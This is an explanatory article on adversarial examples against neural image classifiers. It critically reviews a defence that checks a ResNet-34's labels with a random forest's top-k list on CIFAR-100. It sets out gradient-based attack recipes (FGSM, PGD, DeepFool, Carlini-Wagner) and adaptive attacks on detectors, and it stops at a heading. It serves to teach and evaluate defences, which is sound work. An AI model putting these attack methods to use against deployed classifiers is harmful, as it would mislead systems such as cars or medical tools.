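# Using a classical machine-learning model to check a neural image classifier for adversarial examples

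## Adversarial images and the models involved

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic and outputs a score for each possible class. It may label a photograph correctly but label an altered copy "ostrich", even though a person can hardly tell the two apart. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced one for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

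One proposed defence adds a second, classical model, meaning one with no neural network in it, such as a random forest. The system reports the label from the neural network, called the primary network, and raises an alarm when the second model, called the verifier, disagrees. The verifier is used only to accept or reject the primary network's label. How well this defence can work depends on how attackers find their alterations and how the verifier reaches its own answer.

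### Measuring a small change

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small colour photographs, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole brightness level from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1.

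An attacker wants the altered image x′ to be close to the original x. Two measures of closeness are common, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both for image values on the 0-to-1 scale. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen norm.

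A common budget for CIFAR images is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, or about 0.031. Each of the 3,072 values may rise or fall by up to 8 brightness levels, and all of them may change at once. If they all change by the full amount, the L2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a smaller L2 distance of 1, but the L∞ distance is also 1, about 32 times the budget. The two norms rank these changes in opposite order, so an attack's success rate means little without the norm and the budget. Neither norm models human vision accurately. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, explain that researchers use norms because human vision is so hard to capture in a formula.

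### How an attacker finds the change

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at fooling a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of around 0.06 per pixel, measured the same way, reduced accuracy to zero on the models they were made for.

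The two differ in direction. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights, with the images fixed, to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of the 3,072 input values rose slightly, and the list of these rates is the gradient. Brightening a value raises the loss if its gradient entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative.

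The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so with ε = 8/255 every pixel value moves by exactly 8 levels, in the direction the gradient indicates will raise the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the L∞ budget could raise it further.

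Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a reason why such tiny changes can have a large effect. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n. With 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and ε set to the usual budget, the increase is about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.017. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

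FGSM takes one large step on the strength of one gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and computes the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the central test of their work:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The search begins at a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack of seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8 levels. Suppose one value starts at level 100 and the random start puts it at 97. Seven upward steps would raise it to 111, but the projection stops it at 108.

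PGD's extra steps make it more effective than FGSM. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Two further attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network, rather than working within a fixed limit on the change's size. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty that stays positive until the attacker's chosen wrong class has the highest score. A further setting makes that class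 win by a margin, so that the network misclassifies the image more confidently.

All of these recipes need a gradient, so classical models that lack one might escape them. Only some classical models lack a gradient.

### How four classical models classify an image

Logistic regression multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. With many classes, it computes one such sum per class and predicts the class with the largest. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, so anyone who has the weights can attack the model directly. FGSM, which is an approximation for neural networks, is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This ε is eight times the usual one for CIFAR,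 but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

A support vector machine in its plainest form also computes a weighted sum. Training picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training images on either side. A kernel support vector machine replaces the sum over pixels with a sum over training images:

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x, x_i) + b$$

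Each training image xᵢ has a class yᵢ of +1 or −1 and a weight αᵢ, b is a constant, and the kernel K measures how similar the new image x is to xᵢ. The sign of g decides the class; for more than two classes, engineers combine several such machines. A common kernel is K = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Because this kernel varies smoothly, it has a gradient, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) give in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* as −2γK(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ) for each training image. Their attack uses this gradient to lower the score, staying within a set distance of the original input, until the score hardly falls any further. It continues past the class boundary because a defender could shift the decision threshold slightly to catch an input that only just crosses. They note that the method suits any classifier with a differentiable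 score.

k-nearest neighbours hardly involves training at all. The program stores the training images, finds the k stored images closest to a new one, and returns the most common label among them. A small change to a pixel changes the distances slightly but usually leaves the same neighbours in place, so the answer stays put. Then, at some point, one neighbour drops out, another comes in, and the vote may jump. A function that is flat between jumps has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

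The output of a random forest also changes in steps. The forest consists of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests such as "value 1,407 is above 0.62". Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which assigns a class. The training program grows each tree on a random sample of the training images and chooses each test from a random selection of the pixel values, so the trees differ. The forest combines their votes into a probability for each class. If value 1,407 rises from 0.50 to 0.53, a tree that tests it against 0.62 gives the same output, but a tree that tests it against 0.51 sends the image down another branch.

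The FGSM formula returns zeros for a random forest or k-nearest neighbours, so it gives the attacker no direction. Harmful small changes may still exist, and an attacker can search for them by trial and error. The attacker can also make an adversarial image for a neural network and rely on transfer, which is when one model misclassifies an adversarial example made for another. Logistic regression and most support vector machines are also classical models, but they have gradients that FGSM can use.

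### Rejecting an image and classifying it correctly

Some defenses are meant to make a model classify attacked images correctly, and others are meant to detect and reject those images. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that the primary network labels it a speed limit. A robust classifier would still label it "stop". A detector, such as a verifier, would report only that something is wrong with the picture, and a person or another part of the system would have to decide what to do next. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between these two kinds of defense.

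Results for the two goals cannot be compared directly. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported is the share of images their network classified correctly under attack, whereas a detector could flag every adversarial image without identifying the true class of any of them.

Detectors have two measures of their own. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images flagged. In a ten-image example, a detector gives each image a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. The five adversarial images score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five clean ones score 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

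| Threshold | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also disturbs more honest users. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC in this example is 88%, which means that the adversarial image has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one adversarial image and one clean image. A detector that scores at random gets about 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false alarm rates that a working system needs, because the area includes thresholds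 that no operator would choose. A check with one fixed setting corresponds to a single row of the table.

### What the attacker knows

Every such figure also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full target model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an intermediate, grey-box attacker, who has the training data but not the network's design, trains a substitute network on that data and attacks the substitute. Biggio and colleagues described much the same method for classical targets, in which the attacker collects similar data, labels it by querying the target where possible, and trains an imitation. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that attackers can reliably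 evade kernel support vector machines this way without knowing the exact decision function.

An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their knowledge of the network. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know about the detection technique and attacks only the network. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and the features it uses, but not its internals or training data, and so has to estimate its behaviour. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the internals and training data. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence to fool the network and evade the detector at the same time.

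An attacker's knowledge of the primary network can vary independently of their knowledge of the detector, which makes the term "white-box" easy to misread. An attacker may have every weight of the primary network and not know that a random forest also checks the image. Doing well against that attacker is much easier for a detector than doing well against an adaptive attack.

### A second opinion from a different kind of model

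*Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023) uses a random forest to check a 34-layer neural network. The paper explains the reasoning by comparing the system to an army that adds a radiotelegraph to its satellite link. The telegraph carries far less information, but an enemy who can tamper with the satellite signal cannot use the same method on Morse code, so a mismatch between the two messages reveals the tampering. The paper assumes that the attacker has the network and its weights and knows that some detector is present, but not which one.

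They hypothesize that most classical models are immune to the popular attacks because those attacks exploit the structure of neural networks. A claim this broad is hard to reconcile with the logistic regression that FGSM drove to 99% error. It is more plausible for the random forest and k-nearest neighbours, the two models whose accuracy under attack they plot. The forest is a much weaker classifier than the network, but it can serve as a check without naming the right class, as long as the altered image does not lead it to the same wrong class as the network. An attacker who knew about the forest would try to make both models choose the same wrong class.

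## How the mismatch test works

Alkhowaiter and colleagues reduce the second opinion to a rule with one adjustable number, k. The primary network and the random forest receive the same image. The network, ResNet-34, outputs one label. The forest outputs the k classes to which it gives the highest probability, its top-k list. If the network's label is on the list, the system accepts the image and reports the label. If the label is missing, the system flags the image as forged and reports no label. This rule is the mismatch test:

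$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad f(x) \notin R_k(x)$$

Here f(x) is the network's label for the image x, and R_k(x) is the forest's list. The result does not depend on the label's position within the list or on the network's confidence. With k = 22, a label the forest ranks twenty-second passes, just as one it ranks first does.

### The stop-sign example

The paper's worked example is a photograph of a stop sign that an attacker has altered. The network labels it "speed limit 70". The forest, with k = 3, lists "stop", "roundabout" and "no entry". The network's label is not among them, so the system flags the image. The top row of the table shows this case, and the other rows vary it.

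| Photograph | Network's label | Forest's top-3 list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | speed limit 70 | stop, roundabout, no entry | Flagged: attack detected |
| Altered stop sign | no entry | stop, roundabout, no entry | Accepted: wrong label reported |
| Clean stop sign | stop | stop, roundabout, no entry | Accepted: correct label reported |
| Clean stop sign | stop | roundabout, no entry, speed limit 70 | Flagged: false alarm |

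In the paper's example, the correct label is on the forest's list, but the system does not use it. An attack succeeds if the network's wrong label is on the list. A mismatch can also occur without an attack, since either model can misclassify a clean photograph.

### Why the verifier is not another neural network

A second neural network would be a far more accurate verifier than a forest. Alkhowaiter and colleagues chose a different kind of model after an experiment on transfer. They made adversarial examples for ResNet-34, using photographs from CIFAR-100, and gave the same images to two networks of other designs, VGG16 and DenseNet. These are the shares of images that each network classified correctly:

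| Network | Clean images | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (target) | 77.47% | 34.25% | 25.78% | 25.77% | 22.58% |
| VGG16 | 72.25% | 35.09% | 24.79% | 24.49% | 22.87% |
| DenseNet | 78.69% | 36.19% | 24.84% | 25.0% | 22.7% |

The attacks did about as much damage to the two other networks as to their target, so a second neural network may be fooled by the same attack as the first. The paper compares this to an army that adds a radiotelegraph instead of a second satellite, since one attack could disable both satellites.

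The experiment supports the choice less firmly than it seems to, because it measures only how often each network is right. Two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, and the mismatch test would then flag the image. The figures for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are also surprising, because both attacks did slightly more harm to the network they were not aimed at than to their target. Both look for the smallest change that fools one particular network, so they should harm other networks less.

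Alkhowaiter and colleagues preferred a random forest to a support vector machine, which they considered inefficient with many classes and computationally demanding. They also objected to the amount of computation k-nearest neighbours needs. In the journal version, they acknowledge that attackers have fooled random forests before, in a network intrusion detection system. They kept the forest because the usual attacks on image classifiers rely on gradients, which a forest does not use.

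### Why the forest gives a list

If the forest returned only its top class, it would often be wrong about images that the network classifies correctly, and the system would flag those images by mistake. A longer list is more likely to include the correct class. With k = 100, however, the list contains every class in CIFAR-100, so the test can never flag anything.

Alkhowaiter and colleagues looked for how long the forest's list must be to contain the true class as often as the network's single label is correct. With 22 labels, the list contains the true class for about 77% of the images, which matches the network's accuracy of 77.47%. A random choice of 22 labels would contain the true class 22% of the time, so the forest's ranking carries information about the image.

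The match is a convenient starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that the forest and the network will agree. The forest's list may well omit the true class for some images that the network classifies correctly, and the system flags all of these. Lengthening the list reduces these false alarms, but it also makes the list more likely to include an attacker's wrong class, which would then pass the test.

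### The attacker and the test images

The attacker in this study has access to the network, its weights and its training images, and knows that a detector exists but not which one. This places the attacker between zero knowledge and limited knowledge on the scale that Aldahdooh and colleagues use. The experiment effectively tests a zero-knowledge attacker, because all four attacks target only ResNet-34 and do not try to influence the forest. Alkhowaiter and colleagues expect the system to have a good chance even against an attacker who knows about the forest, but they left that test to future work.

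The test images came from the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-100 test set, sorted separately for each attack. Photographs that the network misclassified before any attack, 22.54% of the total, went into a "misclassified" set, which the comparison of detectors leaves out. The attack was then applied to each of the remaining 7,746 or so. If it fooled the network, the altered image went into the adversarial set; otherwise, the image went into the set of correctly classified images.

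The attacks had these settings and success ratios:

| Attack | Settings | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.007 | 65.75% |
| DeepFool | up to 50 steps, overshoot 0.02 | 99.92% |
| Carlini-Wagner | c = 1, κ = 0, 50 steps, learning rate 0.01 | 98.64% |
| PGD | ε = 0.03, step size 0.004, 40 steps | 98.83% |

For FGSM, 0.007 is a change of about 1.8 brightness levels out of 255. PGD can make a total change of up to about 7.7 levels, in steps of about one level. The overshoot makes DeepFool's change 2% larger than the estimated change needed. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, c is the weight of the penalty and κ is the margin by which the wrong class must lead, so any lead is enough when κ = 0.

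Some of these attack settings are mild. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024), which tests an unrelated detector on CIFAR-100, uses a budget of 8/255 for both FGSM and PGD, about four and a half times the FGSM budget here. It also runs the Carlini-Wagner attack for 500 steps, ten times as many as here. Alkhowaiter and colleagues explain that they kept FGSM small so that people would not easily notice the change, but this is hard to reconcile with their PGD budget, which is four times as large.

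The sorting procedure puts an image in the correctly classified set only if the network still classifies it correctly after the attack, so a stronger attack leaves fewer images in that set. If the success ratios are shares of the 7,746 images, FGSM left about 2,650 in the set, the Carlini-Wagner attack about 105, PGD about 90 and DeepFool 6. The FGSM ratio is exactly 100% minus the network's accuracy under FGSM, which suggests that the ratios may instead be shares of all 10,000 images, in which case DeepFool would have left 8.

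By the paper's definitions, these unaffected images are the clean images used to score the detector. Alkhowaiter and colleagues seem to apply the same definition when they link the detector's FGSM result to the large number of images that FGSM left unaffected. If they followed their definitions literally, they used fewer than ten clean images to calculate the DeepFool score. Using the unaltered originals of all 7,746 photographs would have given them a much larger clean set that was the same for every attack.

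The success ratios also conflict with the accuracies in the transfer experiment. A PGD attack that succeeds 98.83% of the time should leave the network with an accuracy of about 1%, yet the paper reports 22.58%. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack show similar gaps. The two sets of figures cannot have been calculated in the same way on the same images, and the paper does not explain the difference.

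### The reported scores

Alkhowaiter and colleagues compare the mismatch test with four earlier detectors: deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, and NNIF, which combines nearest neighbours with influence functions. All four examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes at its inner layers. The paper reports the following AUC scores, in per cent:

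| Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF | Mismatch test, k = 1 | Mismatch test, k = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.65 | 80.68 | 83.90 | 87.23 | 86.62 | 94.17 |
| DeepFool | 76.71 | 52.25 | 62.05 | 84.20 | 97.57 | 74.17 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.77 | 67.84 | 71.60 | 94.58 | 98.21 | 83.50 |
| PGD | 73.78 | 72.25 | 72.46 | 83.09 | 96.49 | 86.04 |

With k = 1, the mismatch test scores highest against three of the four attacks, by more than 13 points for DeepFool and PGD. Against FGSM, it scores lower than DkNN and slightly lower than NNIF. With k = 22, it scores highest against FGSM and higher than every earlier detector against PGD, but lower than both DkNN and NNIF against the other two attacks. Averaged over the four attacks, the test scores 94.7 with k = 1 and about 84.5 with k = 22, compared with 87.3 for NNIF and about 84.5 for DkNN.

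The claim to outperform earlier detectors therefore depends mostly on k = 1, the setting at which the forest is least accurate. This is puzzling, because a forest that often names the wrong class should also flag many clean images. The paper reports AUC scores but not the detection and false alarm rates that would show whether it does. *PASA* (2024), which proposes a different detector, reports detecting 82.2% of Carlini-Wagner images at a false alarm rate of 1%. That result is for CIFAR-10, so it can't show which detector is better, but an operator could use it for planning.

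An operator would also have to choose k before knowing which attack to expect. Of the two settings, k = 22 works better against FGSM and k = 1 works better against the other attacks. *PASA* criticises detectors that need a different threshold for each type of attack as impractical when the attack is unknown. The same objection applies to the mismatch test if the user wants the best score against every attack.

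It is also unclear whether the earlier detectors were tested under the same conditions. Alkhowaiter and colleagues chose ResNet-34 to match earlier experiments, but they do not state whether they ran the four detectors themselves or copied the scores from earlier papers. If they copied them, the attack settings and clean images may have been different. The paper also says, confusingly, that the comparison uses features from the network's penultimate layers. This probably refers to the earlier detectors, since the paper's diagram shows the forest receiving the image itself, and Alkhowaiter and colleagues list feeding the network's features to the forest as future work.

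The journal version adds one trial with a more accurate network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which classified 92.58% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly. Against FGSM, the mismatch test scored 78.90 with k = 1 and 89.49 with k = 40, both below the corresponding scores for ResNet-34. The journal version attributes the longer list to the wider gap in accuracy between the network and the forest. This suggests that the test works less well when the primary network is more accurate, although the trial covers only one attack.

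### What makes the design attractive

An engineer can add the verifier to a network already in use without changing the network's weights, and the forest needs only ordinary labelled photographs to train on. Adversarial training, the approach that Mądry and colleagues used, instead trains the network itself on attacked images. Because the forest is not trained on attacked images, it also cannot become specialised in one kind of attack. Alkhowaiter and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a detector trained on FGSM images does worse against attacks that were not in its training data, such as DeepFool.

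The mismatch test shares this advantage with other detectors, including *PASA*, which also learns without attack examples. The forest doesn't need adversarial images, but the paper's procedure for choosing k does, because it counts how many of them each list length would catch.

The system also reports only the network's labels, never the forest's, so a weak verifier cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Alkhowaiter and colleagues conclude that the verifier does not affect the accuracy of the network's output. That is true for images the system accepts, but when it flags an image, the user gets no answer, even if the network had the right one. This is partly offset because the test can also catch some of the network's ordinary mistakes, and the researchers count those flags as successes.

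### Follow-up work

Alkhowaiter and his coauthors have published little on the system since. His doctoral dissertation, *Detecting Manipulated and Adversarial Images* (2023), repeats the description and the figures without a new experiment. The journal version still only proposes giving the forest the network's features instead of pixels and testing the system against an attacker who knows about the forest.

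No independent replication seems to be widely known. Scopus, a database of academic citations, had recorded 11 citations of Alkhowaiter and colleagues by early 2026, and one of the citing papers may contain a retest. The paper gives most of the attack settings and names the software library, scikit-learn, but it doesn't give the number of trees in the forest or their depth. Anyone repeating the work would have to guess both, and they affect which classes reach the top-k list.

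## Choosing the list length and counting the false alarms

Adding a class to the forest's top-k list can turn a flag into an acceptance but never the reverse, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate can only fall or stay the same as k rises. Alkhowaiter and colleagues leave the choice of k to the user, who must weigh missed attacks against false alarms.

### Six outcomes and their costs

Their method sorts every decision into one of six outcomes and gives each outcome a weight. These are the weights they suggest for two applications:

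| Outcome | Image | System's response | Driving | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean, network right | Accepted | gain 0.3 | gain 0.7 |
| B | Clean, network wrong | Flagged | gain 0.1 | gain 0.4 |
| C | Attacked, network fooled | Flagged | gain 0.5 | gain 0.1 |
| D | Clean, network right | Flagged | cost 0.1 | cost 0.4 |
| E | Clean, network wrong | Accepted | cost 0.3 | cost 0.1 |
| F | Attacked, network fooled | Accepted | cost 0.8 | cost 0.3 |

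In driving, a missed attack has the highest cost because a car that misreads a stop sign may crash. In healthcare, attacks count for less because a physician usually checks the result anyway. For each k from 1 to 100, a program counts the outcomes on the CIFAR-100 test set and adds up the total cost:

$$f(k) = C_d N_d + C_e N_e + C_f N_f - C_a N_a - C_b N_b - C_c N_c$$

Each N is the number of times an outcome occurs, and each C is its weight. The program selects the k with the lowest total.

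Accepting one more clean image that the network classifies correctly moves that image from outcome D to outcome A, which removes a penalty and adds a gain. With the driving weights, this improves the total by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, while flagging one more attacked image improves it by 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, about three times as much. With the healthcare weights, accepting one more such clean image improves the total by 1.1, while flagging one more attacked image improves it by only 0.4.

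The driving weights give k = 1 for all four attacks. The healthcare weights should favour a longer list, but they give k = 5 only for FGSM and k = 1 for the other three attacks. The mix of images in the test explains this. If the attack success ratios are shares of the 7,746 images that the network first classified correctly, PGD leaves about 90 clean images in outcomes A and D, compared with about 7,655 attacked ones. Accepting all 90 clean images would improve the healthcare total by about 100, while flagging all the attacked images would improve it by about 3,060. With such a mix, almost any weights would give a very short list. Under FGSM, the two improvements would be about 2,920 and 2,040, so the weights affect the choice of k.

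Alkhowaiter and colleagues acknowledge that the success ratios of the three stronger attacks are unrealistic because real attackers would know less about the system. They also used the same test images to choose k and to report accuracy, which may inflate the results slightly.

### A mistake in the printed counting procedure

The counting procedure, as printed, counts too many errors. For each image, the program adds one to A if the image belongs to the set that the network classifies correctly and the forest's list contains the network's label. Otherwise it adds one to D, even if the image was never in that set. It treats the other two sets in the same way. An attacked image that the system correctly flags adds one to C, but also one to D and one to E. Every image adds to three counts instead of one, so the six counts for 10,000 images total 30,000.

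This mistake doesn't affect the choice of k, because each error count is too high by the number of images outside the relevant set, which is the same for every k. An accuracy calculated from the six counts would be badly wrong, however, because it could never exceed a third. The paper reports accuracies of up to 90%, so the researchers must have run different code or divided by the number of images.

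### The AUC of a yes-or-no check

With k fixed, the mismatch test gives each image a yes or a no instead of a score. Its AUC then has a simple form, which Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{detection rate} + \text{clean pass rate}}{2}$$

The clean pass rate is the share of clean images that the system accepts, or 100% minus the false alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 80% of attacked images and accepts 70% of clean ones. Given a random pair of one attacked and one clean image, it flags the attacked image and accepts the clean one 56% of the time. It flags both or accepts both 38% of the time. These ties count as half in the AUC, which is therefore 56% + 19% = 75%, the average of 80% and 70%.

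Muschelli found that scikit-learn, which Alkhowaiter and his coauthors used for their forest, calculates the AUC this way. He considers the result potentially misleading because the curve behind it passes through combinations of detection and false alarm rates that the test cannot achieve. If ties counted as zero, the AUC would be the detection rate multiplied by the share of clean images the test correctly passes, or 56% in this example.

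Another way to compute an AUC for the mismatch test would be to use the position of the network's label in the forest's full ranking of 100 classes as a suspicion score. Varying k from 1 to 100 would then trace a proper curve and give one AUC for the whole system. Since the paper gives separate scores for k = 1 and k = 22, the researchers presumably treated each setting as a separate yes-or-no test.

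### Checking the reported scores

The paper's other figures allow rough estimates of the missing detection and false alarm rates. These estimates are not the authors' own.

At k = 22, the forest's list contains the true class for about 77% of the images. If that share is the same for images the network classifies correctly, the clean pass rate is also about 77%. If an attack is equally likely to produce any of the 99 wrong classes, the network's wrong label is on the list about 21% of the time, because the true class usually takes one of the 22 places and leaves 21 for wrong classes. The detection rate is then about 79%, and the AUC should be about 78%.

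The reported scores at k = 22 range from 74.17 for DeepFool to 94.17 for FGSM. The DeepFool score is plausible, because that attack pushes an image into a neighbouring class, which may well also be on the forest's list. The FGSM score is harder to explain, because it requires a detection rate of at least 88% even if the forest accepts every clean image. The network's wrong label would then be on the forest's list at most 12% of the time, about half as often as a label picked at random.

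The scores at k = 1 are more puzzling. A random wrong label almost never matches the forest's first choice, so the detection rate should be about 99%. An AUC of 97% would then require the forest's first choice to be right for about 95% of the clean images, but this forest's top 22 choices include the right class for only 77% of images. The clean images in the test may have been unusually easy, if they were only the few on which each attack failed, but the forest's first choice would still have to be right for nearly all of them.

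Alkhowaiter and colleagues write that they calculated the AUC between outcome A (clean images correctly accepted) and outcome C (attacked images correctly flagged). This leaves out outcome D (false alarms) and outcome F (missed attacks), which are the only mistakes a detector can make on the two sets of images. A calculation limited to A and C would therefore always give 100%.

They can't have followed this description literally, because none of their scores is 100%. They may have left out only the false alarms, which would make the clean pass rate 100% and allow high scores at k = 1 even with an inaccurate forest. But a longer list could then only lower the score, and the FGSM score rises from 86.62 at k = 1 to 94.17 at k = 22. Neither reading convincingly explains all eight scores.

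### An accuracy that rewards flagging everything

The paper also reports accuracy, which appears to be the share of all 10,000 images that end in outcome A, B or C. At k = 1, accuracy under PGD is 90.04% for every application even though their weights differ, so the accuracy calculation does not use the weights.

A detector that flagged every image would be about 99% accurate on the PGD mix, nine points higher than the mismatch test, although it would never give the user an answer. It would be right about all 7,655 or so images that PGD altered successfully. It would also get credit for the 2,254 clean images that the network misclassified, because outcome B counts as correct. Only the remaining 90 or so images would count against it. It would also score about 99% or more on the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner mixes, where the paper reports 89.84% and 89.68%.

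The FGSM result is more informative because the attack leaves more images unaffected. Flagging every image would score about 73%, or 66% if the success ratio is a share of all 10,000 images. The mismatch test does better at k = 1, scoring 81.14%, but it scores only 70.14% at k = 14, the setting chosen for an application that detects inappropriate content.

Alkhowaiter and colleagues also report FGSM accuracies with and without the misclassified images. For driving, including these images raises the accuracy from 62.81% to 81.14%, which they describe as an improvement. Both figures must be shares of all 10,000 images. If 62.81% were a share of the 7,746 other images, the system could reach only about 71% even by flagging every misclassified image. The lower figure therefore counts none of the misclassified images as correct, so including them could only raise it.

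The difference between the two figures is still useful because it gives the number of misclassified images that the test flagged. At k = 1 it flagged about 1,833 of the 2,254, or 81%. At k = 14 it flagged about 1,006, or 45%, and accepted the other 55% because the network's wrong label was on the forest's list. A random wrong label would be on a list of 14 only about 14% of the time. The rate is probably so much higher for the network's ordinary mistakes because both models confuse classes that look alike.

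### When attacks are rare

In these tests, attacked images outnumber the clean ones that the network classifies correctly, but a working system would probably receive few attacked images. Suppose attackers have altered 10 of the 10,000 images it receives, and its false alarm rate is 23%, the estimate for k = 22. The 9,990 clean images would produce about 2,300 false alarms, so even if the test caught all ten attacks, fewer than 0.5% of its alarms would be real.

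The 23% rate is based on the assumption that the two models' errors are independent, so that the forest omits the true class equally often whether or not the network is right. Some images are probably easy for both models to classify, which would reduce the false alarms. Even at half the rate, there would be about 1,150 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be real.

Other detectors have the same difficulty. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on both detection rate and false alarm rate. The table shows what the average rates for three of them, measured against 18 white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, would give for the same 10,000 images. MagNet flags images that a small network trained on clean images reconstructs poorly. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs on an image and a simplified copy. NIC looks for unusual activations in each layer of the classifier.

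| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 10.1% | 0.8% | 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.9% | 5.1% | 4 | 506 | 0.9% |
| NIC | 78.7% | 10.1% | 8 | 1,007 | 0.8% |
| Mismatch test, k = 22 (estimate) | 79% | 23% | 8 | 2,298 | 0.3% |

The mismatch test was run on a different data set and its rates are only estimates, so the table can't be used to rank it against the others. But with every detector in the table, most alarms would be false. A detector that caught all ten attacks would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real.

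Aldahdooh and colleagues set the threshold of several detectors by fixing the false alarm rate in advance, usually at 5% or 10%. An operator could choose k the same way, by lengthening the list until the system flags only 5% of a set of clean images. This method would need no adversarial examples. But the list would probably have to be much longer than 22 classes, and the system would miss more attacks.

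The cost function also gives a different result when attacks are rare. With the driving weights, catching all ten attacks improves the total by 13, as much as accepting about 33 more correctly classified clean images, so the choice of k would depend almost entirely on clean images. The paper selects k = 1 for driving based on a test in which most images were attacked, and that value may be a poor choice for a car that rarely encounters an attack.

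### When flagging a clean image helps

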